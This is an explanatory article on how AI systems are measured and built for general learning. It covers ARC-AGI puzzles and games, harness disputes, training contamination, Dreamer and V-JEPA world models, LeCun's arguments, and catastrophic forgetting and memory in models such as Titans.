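Each puzzle in the 2019 version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. In an invented example, the inputs show green outlines on a black background. In the outputs, closed outlines are filled with yellow and outlines with a gap are unchanged. The new input contains shapes that were not in the examples, and the solver has to produce the whole output grid correctly.

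The rule needs only the idea of inside and outside. Chollet limited the puzzles to "core knowledge" of this sort, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that language and facts would not help. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help either.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but has harder rules, often with several steps. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, publishes some puzzles and withholds others. It uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models and a fully private set for its competitions, in which programs run without internet access.

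### Five approaches to the puzzles

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used program search. A computer tried combinations of small operations from a hand-written library until one combination turned every example input into its output. For the green outlines, a program could be "find the closed regions, then colour them yellow". But a library of 100 operations allows a million programs with three steps and a trillion with six, and the search fails if the library lacks the right operation.

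Program search still takes very little computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network that searches for short programs that account for the examples. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. They also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, and the combined system scored 31.5%.

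A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. The network could suggest plausible programs that nobody had put in a library, and running them on the examples showed which ones worked. Jeremy Berman then used an evolutionary method to develop the programs, and Eric Pang's system built a library of useful ones as it worked.

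Test-time training changes a network's parameters during the test. A typical system makes many more examples by rotating the given ones and swapping their colours, then trains on them before answering. This method produced the best scores of the 2024 competition. NVARC did the same with a 4-billion-parameter model that had already trained on synthetic puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* instead trained a small transformer from scratch. The training took an hour and a half on one graphics card and used the public training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles, but not the hidden answers.

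Very small recursive networks also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers, and runs both through the same network repeatedly to improve the draft. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It can only solve puzzles of this kind, but its score is good evidence that solving them doesn't require a large model.

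General language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

The table gives the main scores and costs. The figures for Greenblatt, Berman, Pang and the Tiny Recursive Model are from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and NVARC's cost is from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report.

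| Method | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | 2020 winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | not given |
| Program search | AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| Neurosymbolic | Greenblatt | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 43.0% | $40,000 in total |
| Neurosymbolic | Berman | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 53.6% | $2,900 in total |
| Neurosymbolic | Pang | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 26.0% | $476 in total |
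| Test-time training | 2024 competition | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | not given |
| Test-time training | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Test-time training | Vakde | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.67 in total |
| Recursive network | Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-2, public | 7.8% | $252 in total |
| Reasoning model | o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | under $10,000 in total |

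Reasoning models went on to solve almost all of ARC-AGI-2, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 92.5% by July 2026. In the 2026 competition, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, four teams passed 85% and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). By then the methods had largely merged. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its agents, based on an open language model, wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspected and revised the results. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices, none of them decisive on its own.

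Some of this skill may come from extensive training on similar puzzles, which Chollet distinguishes from intelligence. *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI told ARC Prize it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers by program and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether on purpose or not. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a puzzle to the right ARC colours, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but the original puzzles had been public since 2019, so it is weak evidence that Google deliberately trained the model on such puzzles.

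### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In a public game called cd82, for instance, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the corner.

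Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and imitations of existing games. To prevent success by luck, they accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries, though introductory levels could be easier.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. If people typically need h actions for a level and the AI needs a, then, leaving aside a small bonus for beating people, it earns:

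$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not affect the score. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total, so an AI that solves only that level, using twice as many actions as a person, scores 1.7% for the game.

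To set the human standard, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game for the first time. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. The average tester did much worse, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that they would have scored 48%.

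### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's other reports and Faisal's article:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
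| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The early models failed mainly because they misinterpreted what they saw or didn't use it to form a plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from models that scored under 0.5%. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket by its fourth step and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 treated one unfamiliar game as the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push and match shapes, but Opus held on to that belief and never recovered.

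### Which harness is fair

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's model. It shows the model the current grid, the earlier moves and any notes the model wrote in its replies, but provides no tools such as a code interpreter.

In July OpenAI objected that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from only its short notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning between actions and the other, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6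 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder semi-private games, so the two figures don't show which model was better.

Chollet answered that testers should not use harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since published results for both the standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the model provider's own method of keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including "none". On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, runs with the adapter were 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens.

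The adapter is closer to the conditions in which people took the test, since people remember what they were just thinking. The standard harness gives every company identical conditions and keeps notes that outsiders can read, whereas they cannot read the reasoning that an adapter carries forward. The choice also changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by 2 with the adapters.

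Harnesses built for the games raise a different problem, because their designers may be supplying some of the intelligence. In an early test, a harness from Duke University let Opus 4.6 search its own history with code. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against past moves and plan with it. The models reached 99% on the public games, months before Astra. However, anyone can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

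Such methods have since worked on unseen games as well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. The entry that had won an earlier stage used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team observed that hand-made tools made it perform worse. These results suggest that the foundation was too doubtful early on about whether harness gains would carry over to new games, though all of these games share one format.

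### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. The designers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve, as brute-force search does. The foundation noticed an almost all-or-nothing pattern in leading models, which generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules.

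Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its plan, though Opus 5 had already used algebraic notation in July. In a game with coloured bars that change length, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the bars of colours 8 and 10. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. This was in-context learning, since Astra's parameters did not change during a game.

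In a separate test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat this test as a comparison with people.

Astra used actions efficiently but cost much more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The testers received at least $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. The foundation also estimated that the energy a 20-watt brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost exaggerates the gap, because the price of using Astra covers much more than electricity, including chips and staff.

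### Practice before the test

Counting actions measures how much experience a system gains during a game, but Chollet's definition also accounts for what the system learned beforehand. If a developer had trained a model on a million similar games, the model might need very few actions in a new one, and much of its apparent efficiency would come from that training. Such games would suit the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1, because a program can check whether a player has won.

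The best evidence on this point concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an exception, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games despite a far lower total score.

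Ning later agreed that Opus 5's improvement on Witness was broad, though much smaller. The model had most likely gained both some general ability to learn games and some familiarity with the genre. How much each contributed to Astra's score is unknown. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, but not on the scale possible for a machine.

Aguilera Briones objects more broadly that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring only talent for those puzzles. The games are much more varied than the grids and require exploration, but they all use a screen and a few controls, and each level is guaranteed to have a solution. A model that learns such games faster than people might still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

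### After ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, despite OpenAI's talk of an AGI era. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games test only a narrow range of skills. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end, whereas real-world problems are often open-ended.

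When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra passed. But by this reasoning, no test in the series could confirm that a system is AGI. Each version can only show something that people learn easily and machines do not, and ARC-AGI-3 no longer does that.

In September, ARC Prize was considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Faisal reports that the organization now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

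## Dreamer, V-JEPA and learning a model of the physical world

GPT-6 Astra did well in unfamiliar games partly by writing down models of their rules. Another line of AI research starts from such models. On this view, an intelligent system first learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions, and then uses those predictions to decide what to do. AI researchers usually trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). In 1943 he proposed that the mind carries a small model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets people try out alternatives in advance.

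The term "world model" has since become very loose. Melanie Mitchell says it can now stand for everything current AI systems lack, and that nobody knows how much of the world such a model should cover. In the systems below, it means a network that predicts what comes next from the current situation and an action.

### Practising inside a prediction

The Dreamer agents, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, learn to act by practising in situations they predict. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses the actions.

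At each step of a game, the world model computes:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

Here x is the image on the screen, z is a compact code for it, a is the agent's action, and h is a running memory. The model first updates its memory from the previous code and action, then predicts the next code, ẑ, from the memory alone. It then computes the actual code, z, from the new image. Training brings the predicted and actual codes closer together. Other parts of the network use h and z to predict the reward, whether the game will continue, and the image itself. Reconstructing the image keeps the codes informative, because otherwise the network could make them easy to predict by leaving out most of the image.

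The actor can then train without the game. Starting from a situation in its stored experience, it picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward beyond that point. If the actions bring more reward than the critic estimated, training makes them more probable. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so a reward 231 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. In Minecraft, 16 steps last less than a second, so the actor's training depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates of later reward. Meanwhile, the actor plays the real game, and all three networks learn from the new experience.

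DeepMind's earlier MuZero also learned a model, which it used to play board games and Atari video games. Before each move, MuZero searches through possible sequences of moves in its model, whereas Dreamer's actor chooses an action without searching. MuZero's model only has to predict what the search uses, such as the value of a position, and does not have to reconstruct the screen image. Dreamer outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation.

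On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues prevented either the reconstruction of the screen image or the reward and value predictions from shaping the codes. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction. This is good evidence for part of the hypothesis of emergent general intelligence, because the network learned more from a general predictive objective than from the tasks' own rewards.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from robot control to 3D mazes, without any change to its settings. One of the techniques that made this possible compresses large numbers. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the same settings work for games with very different scoring. But Dreamer learned a separate world model for each domain, and Hafner and colleagues leave training a single model across domains to future work.

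### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine better materials and make better tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch. Two years later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set Dreamer 4 a different challenge, to learn from recordings without ever playing:

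| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Own play during training | 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours | None |
| Human play in the training data | None | 2,541 hours of video with mouse and keyboard actions |
| Guidance | Rewards along a sequence of 12 items | Rewards for 20 tasks, and a fixed order of tasks to follow in the test |
| Controls | Simplified, with easier block breaking | Ordinary mouse and keyboard |
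| Length of a game | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Result | Every trained agent found diamonds | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

The results are not directly comparable, because a DreamerV3 agent counted as successful if it found a diamond at any point in training, while Dreamer 4's figure is its success rate over 1,000 test games. Dreamer 4 also could not learn from its mistakes in the real game, which makes its situation closer to that of a robot that could break things or hurt someone while learning by trial and error.

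Dreamer 4 collected only seven diamonds in 1,000 games, but it did much better at the earlier steps, making a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%. For comparison, the team finetuned Gemma 3, a Google model for text and images, to imitate the same recordings. Gemma made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. It had trained on far more data, but with less emphasis on Minecraft, so the result doesn't show that video prediction is better preparation in general.

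Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside Dreamer 4's predictions, with no real game running. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's memory, however, covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

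The model learned most of what it knew from watching video. When the team removed the record of mouse and keyboard actions from all but 100 hours of the video, the model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well. It also predicted them fairly well in two regions of the game, full of unfamiliar blocks and colours, that it had seen only in videos without recorded actions. This matters for robotics because the internet has a lot of video but very few records of what a robot's motors did.

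### Predicting a representation

A model trained to predict the pixels of a video has to guess unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree in the wind, and it is penalized for each leaf it misplaces. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing part of an image or video instead of its pixels. The representation can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball flying past the tree.

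V-JEPA 2 is a version for video, built at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it by removing patches from videos and minimising:

$$\text{loss} = \big\| P(\Delta,\, E_{\theta}(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar{\theta}}(y)) \big\|_1$$

Here y is the complete video and x is the same video with patches missing. The encoder E turns a video into lists of numbers. The predictor P takes the encoded x and the positions Δ of the missing patches, and predicts the numbers the encoder would give for those patches. The loss adds up the differences.

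This loss can fall to zero without the network learning anything. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, the predictor only has to repeat them. Researchers call this collapse. It cannot happen to a model that predicts pixels, because the video fixes its targets, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

To prevent it, Assran and colleagues computed the targets with a second copy of the encoder. The "sg" in the formula stands for stop-gradient, which means that gradient descent never adjusts the copy to make the targets easier. Instead, the copy slowly follows the main encoder:

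$$\bar{\theta}_{\text{new}} = m\,\bar{\theta}_{\text{old}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

where m is slightly below 1. Constant output would still give a loss of zero, but in practice this procedure keeps training away from it. Other JEPAs rule it out explicitly, by requiring each number in the representation to vary from one input to the next and to be uncorrelated with the others. A constant does not vary, so it fails.

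### From internet video to robot arms

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Its largest encoder has about a billion parameters. With a small classifier added, it correctly identified the action in 77.3% of the short clips in a test that depends on motion. Its score for anticipating people's next actions in kitchen videos was 44% higher in relative terms than the previous best model's.

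Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The predictor takes the representation of the current frame and the robot's movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame. To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the goal. A planner uses the predictor to search for a sequence of movements whose predicted result is closest to the representation of that picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new camera image and plans again.

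The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, using a single camera and no reward, even though the training data included only 62 hours of robot video. However, people had to supply pictures of the sub-goals, and choosing the right intermediate steps is a large part of most household jobs.

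*LeMario*, a hobby project Benjamin Bai described in July 2026, trained a small JEPA on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When the goal was farther away, it could not reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. The distance between two representations is a poor guide when the route to the goal first leads away from it, or when many steps look equally good. Dreamer's critic addresses this problem by estimating long-term reward, but it needs rewards to learn from.

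A model can also make good short-term predictions and still be wrong about how its environment works. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that models trained with current objectives fail to recover the process that generates the data or to learn an environment's dynamics faithfully. It also cites evidence that realistic video generators violate basic physical principles.

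### LeCun's case against text

LeCun has argued for years that language models lack the kind of model of the physical world that V-JEPA is meant to learn. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn intuitive physics from sensory input, have a consistent memory, and can plan and reason. He said that reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models alone is "just not going to happen."

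He supports this with a calculation, most recently in an interview that 杨 (2026) reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. It compares the text used to train a large language model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

$$\text{text: } (20\text{ to }30) \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 3\ \text{bytes} = (0.6\text{ to }0.9) \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$
$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

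The arithmetic is right. Both totals are around 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, and 16,000 hours works out to a reasonable 11 waking hours a day. If anything, the report understates the amount of text. It says a person would need thousands of years to read it all, but reading 20 trillion words at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about 460,000 years.

The implications of this comparison are less clear. If a child and a language model receive about the same number of bytes, the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them. Bytes are also a poor measure of information. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. A 100,000-word book takes up 300 kilobytes, which the optic nerve carries in 0.15 seconds. Most of what the eye sends nearly repeats what it sent a moment before, while a physics textbook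 summarizes centuries of experiments that a child could not reproduce just by looking around.

V-JEPA 2 gives another reason to doubt that the volume of data is what matters. It trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a four-year-old is far more capable with ordinary objects. LeCun could answer that children act as well as watch, but then their advantage would come from the kind of experience they have rather than the amount of data.

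People who have been blind from birth reason well about space, objects and causes without any data from the optic nerve. They are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs vision, but not to the claim that it needs a body, because they have touch, hearing and movement. The leading AI models also aren't limited to text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, already listed GPT-4V and Gemini as systems that handle images and text together. LeCun's conclusion about training only on text could therefore be true but have little bearing on current products.

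The better version of his argument is that people rarely write down what everybody knows, such as how a shirt moves when someone folds it. Text also describes actions without letting the reader try alternatives. A 2024 study examined a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map. But a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves did build a usable representation of the board. Sequence models seem to learn the world behind their data in some cases and not in others, so the taxi result cannot establish a general limit.

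### A small text model and a vision model

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University posted a paper reporting that a model with 109 million parameters outperformed language models up to 660 times its size. Some people took the paper as a vindication of LeCun, including an AI influencer quoted by Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*.

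The comparison is about similarity to a vision model, not ability. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, used 1,024 images with captions. For each caption, they found the ten other captions that the text model represents most similarly. For the matching image, they found the ten images that DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, represents most similarly. The score is the overlap between the two lists:

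| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on pairs of texts about the same image | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA trained on two masked copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Chance | | 0.10 |

The small model learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same scene. "A dog running on the beach" and "a puppy by the sea" share a scene but not the wording, so the model learns to ignore the wording. Next-token prediction instead connects a passage with its continuation, which shares the author's style as well as the subject. According to Balestriero and LeCun, a model trained this way therefore devotes more of its representation to style and needs 42 times as many training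 samples to reach the same score.

They also prove that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The proof does not cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which a robot would need.

The small model received information from images indirectly, because an image-captioning program wrote two of the three texts for each picture. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with a text-only paraphrase in a smaller experiment, the overlap fell from 1.07 to 0.60. This indirect information weakens the comparison with Qwen and Llama but does not affect the comparison between training methods, since all the 109-million-parameter models were given the same texts.

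The score is also fragile. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between text and image models falls substantially when researchers use millions of samples instead of about a thousand. With so many images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog are probably very similar dogs, so both models have to capture much finer details to find the same ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) noted that a model's depth and width can distort such scores, and found that text and image models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

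The October paper is stronger evidence against next-token prediction than against training on text. Its best model never received an image, but it organised captions more like a vision model than any language model in the comparison did. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that text lacks what a system needs to understand the physical world. Large language models have also learned some of this structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers took a text-only model's internal vector for a word, rotated it, and added it to an image-describing model's internal representation of part of an image. The second model then reported that the object named by the word was in that part of the image.

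In November, Balestriero and LeCun followed this with *Platonic Reasoning*, which applied the method to practical tasks. This time the small model trained on text about the relevant field, without any matching simulations or recordings. With ten labelled examples to connect it to an encoder for physical simulations, the system scored 66.2 on open questions about the simulations, against 51.3 for the better of two large open models finetuned on the same examples. Models that had already trained on photographs or sounds remained better at those, and a general language model still wrote the answers, so the system supplements language models rather than replacing them.

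### AMI Labs, Genie and robots in late 2026

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, a term LeCun prefers to AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. The October and November papers carry the company's name, but they study representations and do not present a robot or a product.

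Google DeepMind's Genie is a different kind of world model, which generates scenes that a user can move around in. In September 2025 Hafner and colleagues, also at the company, wrote that Genie 3 could produce diverse scenes but accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Such models still struggled with the precise physics of objects and often needed many chips to run one scene in real time, which made them hard to use for training agents.

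*PAN 2* (November 2026) combines the competing approaches. A language model keeps a written description of the state of the world and predicts how it will change, and a video generator renders the prediction. The written state can draw on what language models know about kitchens or tools, and the video supplies details that text leaves out. If this works well, LeCun may be right that AI needs a world model but wrong that language models can't lead to one. The paper lists touch, sound, the sense of body position and much longer simulations as open questions.

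Robots are a harder test of generality than games because every home is different, objects break, and robots can't practise faster than real time in the physical world. In June 2026, general-purpose robots were still largely a goal for start-ups. That month, AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) described the computer scientist Louis Castricato, who had come to feel after years of studying language models that he was reaching a dead end. V-JEPA 2's arms were still far from passing Wozniak's proposed test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot would have to find the coffee, work out how to use an unknown machine and deal with a spill, without anyone giving it a picture of each step.

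## Hope and models that keep learning after training

A language model normally can't form lasting memories after its developer releases it, because its parameters stop changing. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

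Chatbots can seem to remember their users. Anthropic's Claude does this by saving information from chats in a separate database that it can search later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In continual learning in the strict sense, the model's parameters themselves keep changing as it gains experience. The main obstacle is that new training tends to damage what a model has already learned.

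### Catastrophic forgetting

A network with only two parameters is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right output is 1. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is −1. Both parameters start at zero:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
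| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Task A, then task B | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Both tasks together | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows that the network can perform both tasks. But while it trains on B alone, the loss doesn't include errors on A, so gradient descent changes w₁ to suit B and ruins the answer to A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A company that trains a chatbot only on its own procedures could make it worse at French in the same way.

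Retraining on the old and new data together avoids the problem, but *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as too expensive for frequent updates. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. This protects old skills but limits the model's ability to learn new ones.

### Titans and memory during reading

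Google's *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) confines learning after training to a small, separate memory network. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *Titans* therefore limits attention to a short stretch of text and uses the memory network to store what came before.

As in attention, the model computes a key and a value for each token. The memory network tries to predict the value from the key, and changes according to its error:

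$$\text{error}_t = \| M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \|^2$$
$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \text{error}_t \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here k and v are the key and value of token t. M is the memory network, or the network's parameters where the formula adds to M. The paper calls the slope of the error, ∇error, "surprise", and θ sets how strongly it changes the memory. S accumulates recent surprise, and η sets how much of S carries over from the previous token. α is the fraction of the old memory that the network erases at each step.

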